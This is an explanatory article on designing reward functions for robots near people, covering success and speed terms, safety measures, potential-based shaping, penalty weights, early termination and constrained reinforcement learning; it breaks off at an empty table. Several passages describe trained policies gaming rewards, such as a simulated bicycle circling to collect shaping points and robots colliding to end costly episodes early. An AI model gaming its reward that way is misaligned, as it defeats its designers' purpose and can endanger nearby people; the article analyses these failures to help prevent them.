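# Safety, speed and success as reward signals for robots that work near people

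## How robots learn from reward, and what safe, fast and successful mean

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule gives each action a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. Robotics companies and laboratories use this method to make robot arms and humanoid robots quicker and more reliable, and some of these robots work within reach of people. A robot trained this way improves at whatever the score measures, so its behaviour near people depends on how its designers score finishing the task, finishing it quickly and not hurting anyone.

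### A robot arm and an open hand

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick a screw off a person's palm, with precision workshops in mind. A gripper can hardly lift so small an object without touching the skin, so they accepted gentle contact as part of the task and treated hard contact as the danger.

The arm learned in simulation, where a flat plate represented the hand. At each time step the control program receives nine numbers, three each for the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity. It returns three numbers that set how far the gripper moves along each axis. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. Here an episode ends when the robot grasps the object or after 150 steps, and the next one begins with the hand in a different position.

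The *reward function* is the rule that gives the robot a number at each step. In *ContactRL*, the robot loses points in proportion to its distance from the hand and gains 500 when it reaches the object. Contact adds a safety term. Its formula has separate cases for forces up to 50 newtons (about the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and for larger forces, but both reduce to 50 minus the force. Before weighting, a touch of 10 newtons adds 40 points and a blow of 60 newtons subtracts 10. Two smaller terms concern jerky movement and step size. The step-size term is meant to encourage long steps at first and short ones near the hand, so that the task takes less time.

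Training aims at the highest total over the episode, known as the *return*:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The factor γ (gamma) *discounts* rewards, making them worth less the later they arrive. Mulkana and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a bonus of 500 points is worth about 303 at the start of the episode if it arrives after 50 steps, and about 111 if it arrives after 150. Discounting would favor policies that earn the bonus sooner even without the term for step size.

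The 500-point bonus alone would be a *sparse* reward. An untrained arm that moves more or less at random seldom reaches the palm, so it would seldom receive any signal. The distance term indicates at every step whether the arm is getting closer. Adding such terms is called *reward shaping*. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a 2026 account by Humanoid, a company that builds humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, gives three objections to it: the terms must be retuned for each task, they may require information that a real robot lacks, such as an object's exact location, and policies find unforeseen ways to collect them. The last problem is *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on the written reward while failing its purpose. Humanoid uses a single reward for success, adds small penalties for errors such as a failed grasp, and relies on discounting to create time pressure.

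### Success and speed

Success is a yes-or-no label on an episode, and its meaning depends on how it is defined. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Such a model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. An espresso counted as a success if the robot completed every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as spilling the coffee. In one of Humanoid's tasks, the robot takes an item from a cluttered tote and hands it to a person. The attempt fails if it lasts longer than 30 seconds or if the robot reports a pick that it did not make. Both definitions include a time limit, but neither of Humanoid's two kinds of failure concerns how the robot touched the person.

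Designers measure speed in steps or seconds per episode, in cycle time, or in *throughput*, which is successful completions per hour. In the palm task, Mulkana and colleagues compared their policy with one trained by an established method called constrained policy optimisation. The established method's policy averaged 0.35 seconds and succeeded in a third of its attempts, while theirs averaged 0.50 seconds and succeeded in roughly 87%. Ranking by time alone would put the less successful policy first. Throughput avoids that mistake because a failed attempt adds nothing to it. Throughput can also differ from the number of cycles per hour, because one cycle can move several items. Humanoid's baseline for moving steel rings, a policy trained only to copy human operators, took 27.2 seconds per cycle, or about 132 cycles an hour, but moved 291 rings an hour.

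Amin and colleagues build speed directly into the reward. Their robot loses one point per step, gets zero on the final step if it succeeds, and takes a large extra penalty if it fails. They do not discount these rewards. The formula has no safety term, so an unsafe act lowers the score only if it slows the robot or leads the human rater to mark the episode as a failure.

### Three ways to measure safety

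*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines harm and risk as they are used in machinery safety. Harm is injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of possible harm with its probability. Experimenters cannot wait for injuries, so they measure something they expect to correlate with injury.

One candidate is contact force. Pagliarani and colleagues define a margin for it,

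$$\rho_F = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}},$$

which is positive while the force F stays under the limit and negative once it passes. With a limit of 50 newtons, a touch of 10 gives a margin of 0.8 and a blow of 60 gives −0.2. The limit itself is not one number. According to the review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the relevant technical specification sets a separate maximum for each body region and allows at least twice as much in contacts shorter than half a second. Force limits also say little about sharp tools or trapped fingers, for which Pagliarani and colleagues call for further criteria.

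A second family of measures uses distance and time, so they can be calculated before any contact. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports how many times a robot crossed a safety boundary by more than 10 millimetres, and how far. Time to collision is the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so at one metre and half a metre per second, it is two seconds. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns robots that follow a person, instead divides by the robot's own forward speed, so the measure is undefined when the robot is standing still, even if someone is walking into it. In episodes that ended in a collision, the median closest distance recorded was about 0.46 metres, so the distance was evidently not measured from surface to surface. A minimum distance is hard to interpret without knowing which points it was measured between.

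The remaining measure is *perceived safety*, how safe a person feels near the robot. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires and sometimes record heart rate or skin conductance, according to *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025). The paper's index combines distance and stopping distance, then raises the result to a power fitted to each person. The same robot motion can therefore score 0.5 for someone with an exponent of one and 0.25 for someone with an exponent of two.

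These measures can give opposite results for a single motion. A pickup in which the gripper presses on the palm with 8 newtons is safe by the force measure, with a margin of 0.84. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handovers in the other direction, from robot to person, counts any contact between the hand and the robot's arm or gripper as a safety failure, so the same press would fail by that rule. Whether the person felt safe is a separate question, which Mulkana and colleagues left for later work. In their trials on a real arm, they recorded force at the robot's wrist but did not ask about comfort.

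People can also react badly to a motion that could not injure them. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues had 29 participants answer a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm approached at 0.25 to 1 metre per second and stopped 25 centimetres or less from the tablet. Coders searched video of the participants for blinks, jerked shoulders and frozen postures. The concern was as much physical as psychological, because a startled person moves suddenly and without control, and may move into danger.

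Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot Using a Predictive Social Force Model*, found a milder conflict between safety and comfort. Ten men walked towards a wheeled robot in a corridor, 200 times in all. Controllers based on time to collision slowed earlier, left more time before a possible collision and nearly stopped just before reaching the person. Some participants took the near-stop for hesitation and reported more discomfort. The conflict did not appear in the group's median ratings, where one of these controllers scored highest for comfort, with 4 out of 5 against 3 for the others. People can also feel less safe when there is no physical risk. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), three of ten participants felt less safe with a vehicle in virtual reality, although they knew that it could not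 hit them.

### Who or what supplies the labels

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a safety signal can be a reward, a label or a cost. A *safety cost* is a number that records violations separately from the reward. Some of these signals come from instruments, such as a force sensor in the wrist or a camera that tracks the body, which give readings many times a second at almost no expense. A reading becomes a label only through a hand-written rule, such as the 50-newton limit or the no-contact test. Humanoid's rule uses *early termination*, which halts the robot and ends the episode, along with any reward still to come, when the force at the wrist crosses a threshold.

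Other labels have to come from people, such as the raters who decided whether each of Amin and colleagues' episodes had succeeded. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers studies in which people gave ratings, chose between two robot behaviours, corrected the robot or demonstrated the task.

When an operator supervising a robot takes over or stops it, this *intervention* also serves as a training label. Humanoid plans to count each one as a failure that the policy should learn to avoid. Amin and colleagues label the operator's corrective actions as good ones to copy. They warn that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do not teach subtler qualities such as overall speed. An intervention alone also doesn't show why the operator stepped in, for example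 whether they feared for someone's fingers or only saw a bad grasp.

Gu and colleagues consider human oversight of complex real-world training too labour-intensive to be practical. One way round this is a *reward model*, a network trained on examples that people or rules have already labelled. It then predicts a reward from video or sensor data without a person present. If the examples contain few dangerous moments, the model has little data from which to learn to recognise danger.

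### What copying people leaves out

Most robots that learn to handle objects do so without reward. Operators steer the robot through the task by remote control, and a network learns to reproduce their actions. Amin and colleagues write that a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, and that its small errors compound. Humanoid criticizes imitation because the policy inherits the demonstrator's speed and never learns the consequences of failure.

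Imitation policies inherit the operator's pace and often run more slowly than they need to, according to *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), but engineers can reduce this problem by speeding up the recordings before training. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports that human operators in a set of simulated tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement per step that the controller allowed. Doubling the speed of all the recorded movements cut success at picking up a can from 92% to 60%, because many of the merged commands required more movement than the arm could deliver. When Li and colleagues merged consecutive commands only while the sum stayed within the limit, success was 96% and successful episodes fell from 110 steps to 92. Across the harder tasks, they compressed human demonstrations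 by up to 1.89 times. Humanoid's reinforcement learning on the ring task reached 1.5 times the speed of the demonstrations on real hardware, where gains are harder to get. Even so, these figures do not suggest that speed alone requires a reward. Li and colleagues measured success and time, but not safety.

It is hard to teach a robot about failure by editing recorded demonstrations, because they show competent people doing the task properly. The recordings contain few collisions or crushed objects, and they don't measure how bad these would be. Some demonstrations may use too much force, and a robot trained to copy them will do the same. With a reward, a bad outcome lowers the robot's score, and training makes the actions that led to it less likely.

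Gu and colleagues point out that a robot learning purely by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. This is acceptable if the result is a dropped screw, but not if it is a broken finger. Mulkana and colleagues therefore trained in simulation and, on the real arm, added a *safety filter*, which separately checks each action and alters it if it would break a safety rule. The filter capped the moving gripper's energy, equivalent to a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second.

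### Frequent successes, rare injuries

Each episode records whether the robot succeeded and how long it took. At the rates Humanoid describes, a robot at one work station repeats its task thousands of times a day and learns something about both success and speed each time. Harm should almost never occur, so the robot has the fewest examples to learn from about safety, which matters most to the person nearby.

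The scarcity affects testing as much as training. With the filter in place, Mulkana and colleagues ran 360 pickups from the hands of 12 people, and the force stayed below 10 newtons every time. This is good evidence about ordinary pickups but weak evidence about rare ones. Even if the trials were fully independent, 360 without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 0.8%. At that rate, a robot doing a thousand pickups a day would exceed the limit about eight times a day. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a single unexplained lunge or spike in force may outweigh many normal trials, and an average over trials would hide it.

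Researchers tend to measure what is easy to count. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) notes that they tend to judge handover methods by approach time and success rate. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) finds that the field's measures are not standardised and rarely assess extreme events. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of learning from human feedback, of which one measured perceived safety. Asking people more often does not necessarily help. In Coroiu and colleagues' own virtual-reality experiment, participants who answered a prompt at regular intervals said 93% of the time that the robot had kept enough distance, which left few warnings to learn from.

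Designers therefore train robots on events more common than injury, such as a force above a threshold or a hand inside a boundary. How well this protects people depends on which event they choose. Humanoid reports that its force-triggered stops became rarer as training went on, but it introduced them to keep the robot's own structure from overloading. Its results for handing items to people cover throughput, success, grasp attempts and duration.

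## Adding success, speed and safety into one reward

Training ranks policies by a single number, the return, so a designer who has labels for success, speed and safety must combine them. The usual way is a weighted sum. In its simplest form, the reward at time step $t$ is

$$r_t = B s_t - c - \lambda k_t$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 on the step that completes the task and 0 on every other step, and $B$ is the bonus for success. The constant $c$ is subtracted on every step, so finishing sooner earns more reward. The term $k_t$ records safety violations, for example as 1 on any step when the contact force passes a limit, and $\lambda$ is the *penalty weight*. Doubling $B$, $c$ and $\lambda$ together does not change the best policy, so only their ratios matter. Under this reward, avoiding one violation is worth up to $\lambda/c$ extra steps, and it takes $\lambda/B$ successes to offset one violation.

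### What each term does

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, gives a complete example. A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal beyond two pillars, whose size and exact position it does not observe. Reaching the goal earns 5 points. Each step subtracts 0.05 points plus the distance to the goal in metres, and each step inside a pillar subtracts a further 0.2. Smaller terms reward progress and discourage sudden changes of speed. At 0.3 metres from the goal, a detour that adds one step loses 0.35 points, while a step inside a pillar adds a penalty of only 0.2. The reward therefore penalises a collision less than a short delay, even though it has a safety term. The simulated pillars have no solid body, and the collision penalty applies only when one point on the gripper enters a pillar's outline. It does not depend on the rest of the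 arm or the force of contact.

A reward can encourage speed through a penalty for each step or through discounting. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a step penalty on its own. Their simulated two-jointed arm lost one point per step until its fingertip came to rest on a target. They also trained the arm with a reward based on distance and with one that gave a point for each step spent on the target. Over 30 training runs with each reward, the arm with the step penalty learned more slowly, but its final policies reached the target two to three times sooner. The task had no obstacles, and Vasan and colleagues recorded no safety data.

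A reward can favour speed through a penalty at each time step or through discounting, which needs no separate penalty. A step penalty makes the total reward negative unless the success bonus is large enough to offset it, whereas a discounted success bonus is always positive. This difference matters a great deal when safety violations end the episode, because a robot can then avoid further step penalties by committing a violation.

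A penalty per violation is zero whether the gripper passes one millimetre or ten centimetres from a pillar. Because the arm also loses points for time, the highest-scoring path passes very close to the surface. Hao therefore adds a penalty for coming near. It begins 80 millimetres from the pillar and rises with the square of the distance the gripper moves inside that limit, to about 0.4 points per step at 40 millimetres from the pillar and 1.5 at the surface. Arms trained with this term kept about 48 millimetres clear instead of about 10, and their paths were about 19% longer.

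### Shaping terms that cancel

Hao's proximity penalty is meant to change the robot's final behaviour. Many other added terms are meant only to help it learn sooner, but a badly designed one can change the final behaviour too. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A forward move now gains 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it scores highest by never reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting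 point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a hint must take to avoid this. The designer first assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, to every state $s$ that the robot can be in. A state nearer the goal might get a higher potential. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

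Their theorem holds that adding $F$ leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The reason is that the terms cancel when they are added up over an episode. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which removes the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that the first step added. Over $T$ steps this leaves

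$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. For the bicycle, the corrected hint subtracts 3 points for each backward move, so a round trip again loses 2 points, as it did without the hint. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, adding a term of any other form may make a worse policy score highest.

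Such a term can speed up learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a robot trained with it makes the same updates as one trained without it that starts with the potential as its first estimate of how good each state is. A poor potential can slow learning, but training eventually corrects for it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this tolerance. It uses a model that interprets images to supply the potential, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is wrong or changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the conditions under which the guarantee still holds given the complications of real training software, such as stored experience and rescaled rewards.

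The same cancellation makes a potential useless for teaching lasting caution. Suppose a designer gives low potential to states in which the gripper is close to a person's hand. The robot loses points as it approaches the hand and regains them as it withdraws, apart from the discount, which the formula already allows for. A policy that passes 5 centimetres from the hand and one that passes 50 centimetres away finish with the same adjustment. If the close pass scored higher under the original reward, it still does under the shaped reward. Hao's penalty changes the ranking because the robot loses points on every step spent near a pillar and never regains them. A violation penalty works for the same reason. Researchers do use the term "safe" reward shaping, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that "safe" there means the shaping is guaranteed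 not to harm learning, rather than that it protects people.

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, which is easy to overlook. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that training episodes often end in states with nonzero potential, and that this can change which policy is best. The error can even reward harm. Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 1 at a person's palm, and a hard blow to the palm ends the episode after 10 steps. With γ at 0.99, the leftover term $\gamma^{10}\Phi(s_{10})$ is worth 0.904, the same as a 1-point success at that moment. Setting the potential of every final state to zero, including those reached by a violation, removes this bonus.

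### Two routes to the same goal

A small example with made-up numbers shows the effect of a violation penalty. A robot can take a fast route of 10 steps, with a 5% chance of a violation, or a slow route of 20 steps, with a 0.5% chance. The reward for success is 1, γ is 0.99, and a violation ends the episode. There is no penalty per step, and standing still gives no reward.

Without a penalty, the fast route is worth $0.95 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.859$ and the slow one $0.995 \times 0.99^{20} = 0.814$. The best policy takes the fast route and commits ten times as many violations. A penalty $P$ for each violation, left undiscounted to keep the sums simple, lowers the value of the fast route by $0.05P$ and of the slow route by $0.005P$. The slow route becomes the better one when

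$$P > \frac{0.859 - 0.814}{0.05 - 0.005} \approx 1.01$$

The slow route's own value reaches zero at $P = 0.814/0.005$, or about 163. Above that, the robot does best by not moving.

| Penalty per violation | Fast route | Slow route | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.859 | 0.814 | 0 | Fast route |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.764 | 0 | Slow route |
| 50 | −1.641 | 0.564 | 0 | Slow route |
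| 200 | −9.141 | −0.186 | 0 | Standing still |

Any penalty between 1.01 and 163 produces the same behaviour here, so a rough guess at the weight is enough. The range is this wide because the slow route in this example is ten times safer for a small loss of value. The example also shows that a penalty can change behaviour only by changing which option is best. If the robot has not learned a slow route, a larger penalty can only make it stand still.

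Early termination already reduces the penalty needed to make the slow route score higher. If the robot could continue after a violation and still succeed, the fast and slow routes would be worth 0.904 and 0.818 before the penalty, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.92. But termination removes only future reward, which in this example is at most one success, so without a separate penalty, an injury reduces the total reward by no more than the value of one finished task.

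The discount also matters. At γ = 0.95, delay reduces the return more, so the penalty must exceed about 4.7 before the slow route wins. Without discounting, the slow route wins even with no penalty, 0.995 to 0.95, because its only disadvantage was time. A designer who lowers γ to get a faster robot therefore also makes violations count for less relative to delay, even if the penalty weight stays the same.

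Knox and colleagues propose a test for finding how much risk a given penalty allows. The designer finds the probability of success at which attempting the task and doing nothing have the same expected reward. If the reward is 1 for success, $-P$ for a violation and 0 for doing nothing, that probability is $P/(1+P)$, ignoring discounting. A penalty of 1.01 gives about 50%. With this penalty, which is just large enough to make the robot choose the slow route, the robot would also attempt a task in which nearly half of attempts end in a violation, if that were the only task on offer. For the robot to refuse anything riskier than one violation in 10,000 attempts, the penalty must be about 10,000. With that penalty the robot rejects both routes, which is the right decision by that standard.

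Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and found nine with enough detail for such calculations. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to crashing halfway to the destination than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have been acceptable. This comparison measured safety in kilometres per collision and ignored how severe the collisions were. Knox and colleagues also consider the defence that a heavy crash penalty makes an unskilled car learn to stay parked. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty to its true value during training.

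Theory can say how large a penalty is large enough, at least when the right actions can avoid failure altogether. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a finite threshold exists, and that above it every policy that maximises the penalised reward also maximises the original reward among those that never fail. The threshold depends on the rewards, the discount and the longest delay between an irreversible mistake and the failure it causes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares two extremes to find a sufficient charge. The least rewarding safe behaviour earns $r_{\min}$ on every step forever. The most rewarding unsafe behaviour earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, then fails and pays $C$ on every step from then on. The safe behaviour scores higher if

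$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps of the mistake, and about 0.65 if it can take 50. Because $C$ applies at every step from failure onward, these values are equivalent to single penalties of about 11 and 65 at the moment of failure. Harm that develops slowly needs a larger penalty because discounting reduces the effect of later penalties.

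In the two-route example, chance affects the outcome and no moving robot is perfectly safe. For tasks of this kind, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a threshold penalty above which the best policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. The threshold rises with the length of the task and the influence of chance on the outcome. The proof assumes that every episode eventually reaches either the goal or an unsafe state, which rules out standing still. In a small simulated grid where the robot had to avoid lava, penalties larger than needed lengthened training.

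### When ending the episode backfires

Ending an episode early is meant to punish the robot, but it benefits the robot if the remaining rewards are mostly negative. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, with no discounting and no success bonus, and needs 10 steps to finish. Finishing scores −10. A collision at step 3 ends the episode at −3, minus any collision penalty. Finishing scores higher only if that penalty exceeds 7, the points saved by skipping the last seven steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which the goal is two moves from the start and an unsafe state is one move away. At −1 per move, the best policy enters the unsafe state unless the penalty for doing so exceeds 2.

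Let $V$ be the total reward the robot can expect from now on if it avoids a violation, and $P$ the penalty for committing one. Committing a violation that ends the episode is worth $-P$, so in general the robot has a reason to avoid it only if $V > -P$. If termination is the only deterrent, $P$ is zero and $V$ must be positive.

A large bonus for success does not guarantee this, since $V$ depends on how likely the robot is to succeed. Suppose success earns 1 point and each failed grasp loses 0.2. A half-trained robot that expects two more failed grasps and has a 30% chance of eventual success has an expected remaining reward of $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. It would do better to hit something and end the episode, which gives a remaining reward of zero. A skilled robot with a 90% chance of success and an average of half a failed grasp to come expects $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, which it would lose by hitting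 something. Penalties for recoverable errors can therefore remove the deterrent against collisions when the robot makes the most errors. Humanoid's reward includes small penalties of this sort, and their sum must stay below the value of the expected success.

A failure in Hao's preliminary runs fits this account. When each episode ended at a collision, the policy without the proximity penalty collided in 100% of training episodes. Hao treats this as a failure to learn and does not trace the cause, but the coefficients may explain it. A robot that wanders for all 100 steps at 0.3 metres from its goal loses 35 points, while a collision loses it only 0.2. A trained robot could score higher by collecting the 5-point bonus, but an untrained one has not yet discovered it. Hao fixed this by letting the episode continue after a collision, which is possible only because the simulated arm passes through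 the pillars unharmed.

Penalties for waiting create the same hazard. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, ends a vehicle's episode and subtracts 6 points when a collision force reaches 25 newtons. To stop vehicles from learning to stand still, it also subtracts 0.05 points for each step at less than 1 metre per second. At 30 steps per second, a vehicle loses as many points by waiting four seconds as by colliding, and it loses 75 points by standing still for a full 50-second episode. A vehicle that can drive on does better than with either option because it earns points for progress. For one that has to wait, whether waiting is worse than colliding depends on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.99, even an endless wait would lose no more than 5 points, slightly less than the collision penalty. A robot arm that must pause whenever a person reaches into its workspace would face a similar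 choice if it were penalised for each time step.

One safeguard is to make the penalty for termination larger than the total penalties the robot could avoid by ending the episode early. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, proved that ending episodes when the robot violates a safety limit yields the same best policy as maximising reward under that strict limit, provided the reward for termination is low enough. They also note that a robot whose episodes end at the first mistake sees few situations and learns little about the rest.

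Another safeguard is to keep every reward at zero or above, so that the robot can never gain by stopping. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) assumes this and also makes termination gradual. A violation cuts the current reward and all later ones by a fraction δ, which grows with the size of the violation and reaches 1 only for rules the robot must never break. In a simulated walking test with more than 60 rules, training that cut off all future reward at any violation earned nothing. The gradual version earned an average of 683 points and exceeded a motor torque limit 0.5% of the time. The team then ran the learned policies on a real four-legged robot. The rules were there to protect the machine, covering torque, foot impacts and collisions of the knees and body, and none concerned people nearby.

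The fraction δ reduces penalties as well as rewards. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that this causes a problem if a designer subtracts a penalty for energy use or jerky motion. If a step earns 1 point and incurs penalties of 1.4, the net reward is −0.4, and a violation with δ = 0.25 raises it to −0.3. The motions that use the most energy also tend to break the limits on speed and torque, so δ reduces the penalty for the motions that the designer wants to penalize in full. They replace each penalty with a bonus, $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where ψ is the energy or jerk and μ sets the scale. The bonus is 1 when ψ is zero and approaches zero as ψ grows, so the total reward can never be negative and a violation can only lower it.

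Adding a constant to the reward, so that each step earns +1 instead of −1, suits robots that walk or hold a pose for a fixed period, because it gives them a reason to avoid termination. For a robot that should finish a task and stop, it conflicts with speed, because the robot can earn more by delaying the end of the task. A reward that is zero until success, with later success discounted more, encourages the robot to finish quickly. Because the remaining reward is never negative, the robot also gains nothing by ending the episode without success. The choice between a per-step penalty and discounting therefore affects safety as well as speed.

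### Compromises that no weight selects

Even a well-built weighted sum cannot produce every reasonable compromise. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The scores of all such policies form the *Pareto front*. The scores of both routes in the earlier example lie on it, because the fast route has higher discounted success and the slow route has fewer violations.

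A middle route of 15 steps with a 3% chance of violation has a discounted success of $0.97 \times 0.99^{15} = 0.834$. It has higher discounted success than the slow route and is safer than the fast route, so it is Pareto optimal too. Yet no penalty makes it the best choice. The fast route scores highest when the penalty is below 1.01, and the slow route scores highest when it is above 1.01. At 1.01, those two tie at 0.809 and the middle route reaches only 0.804. On a graph of success against violations, the middle route lies in a dent below the straight line that joins its neighbours. Maximising a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight edge towards the front until it touches, so it cannot select a route at the bottom of a dent.

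Choosing between routes at random can fill the dent in the front. A robot that takes the fast route in a random 56% of episodes and the slow route in the rest commits violations in 3% of episodes, the same as the middle route, and its average discounted success is slightly higher, at 0.839. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can recover the whole front if policies may act at random, but they can miss some *deterministic* policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run average costs, the front lies on the surface of a solid with flat faces. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and mixtures of those policies fill the faces.

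The mixture and the middle route have the same average risk, 3%, but they are hardly equivalent for people near the robot. With the mixture, a person faces a 5% risk in some episodes and 0.5% in others, and cannot tell in advance which it will be. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that users often prefer deterministic policies for reasons of safety, accountability and interpretability, and that the front can have concave regions like this dent when only such policies are allowed.

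Designers can reach such policies by combining the measures differently. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* favours Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises a policy's largest weighted shortfall from the best available score on any measure. Suppose the full gap between the fast and slow routes counts as 1 on each measure. The fast route then has a shortfall of 1 on safety, and the slow route has a shortfall of 1 on discounted success. The middle route's shortfalls are 0.55 and 0.56, so this rule selects it. *Divide and Conquer* instead breaks the search for the front into a series of problems that each maximise one measure under limits on the others. In the example, limiting violations to 3% would select the middle route from the three deterministic options.

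## Treating safety as a limit instead of a penalty

To choose a penalty weight, a designer has to decide how many successes one violation is worth, and few people could justify a number. A limit, such as at most one violation in a hundred episodes, is easier to state and to check. *Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises reward while keeping expected safety violations under such a limit.

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out for robots that may harm people working nearby. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for doing so. The constrained version adds a safety cost $k_t$ at each step and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

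$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total safety cost. If $k_t$ is 1 at a violation that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ is the share of episodes with a violation. Achiam and colleagues discount the costs as well as the rewards, but the example below does not discount the costs.

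Doubling the success bonus may make the best policy riskier when safety violations carry a fixed penalty, but it doesn't change how many violations a limit permits.

### Raising and lowering the penalty

The usual way to solve the constrained problem turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts the weight during training. It starts from the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,[J_C(\pi) - d], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

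If a policy keeps to the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals $J_R$. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and $L$ falls without bound as λ grows. The policy whose lowest value of $L$ over all λ is highest therefore solves the constrained problem.

We can also reverse the order and choose the policy first, for a given λ. Since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, this step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda k_t$, so λ is a penalty weight. We then find the λ that makes the resulting maximum as low as possible. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that the two orders give the same value.

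After each batch of episodes, the training program compares the average safety cost $\hat J_C$ with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,[\hat J_C - d]\right)$$

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. The policy then trains with the new penalty, the robot runs another batch, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the cost is over the limit and can fall when it is under.

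The two-route example from the previous section illustrates the loop. The fast route has a 5% chance of a violation and the slow route has a 0.5% chance, and the two score equally at a penalty of 1.01. Suppose the limit is 1%, α is 10, λ starts at zero, and training finds the best policy in every round.

| Round | Multiplier λ | Best route | Violations | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
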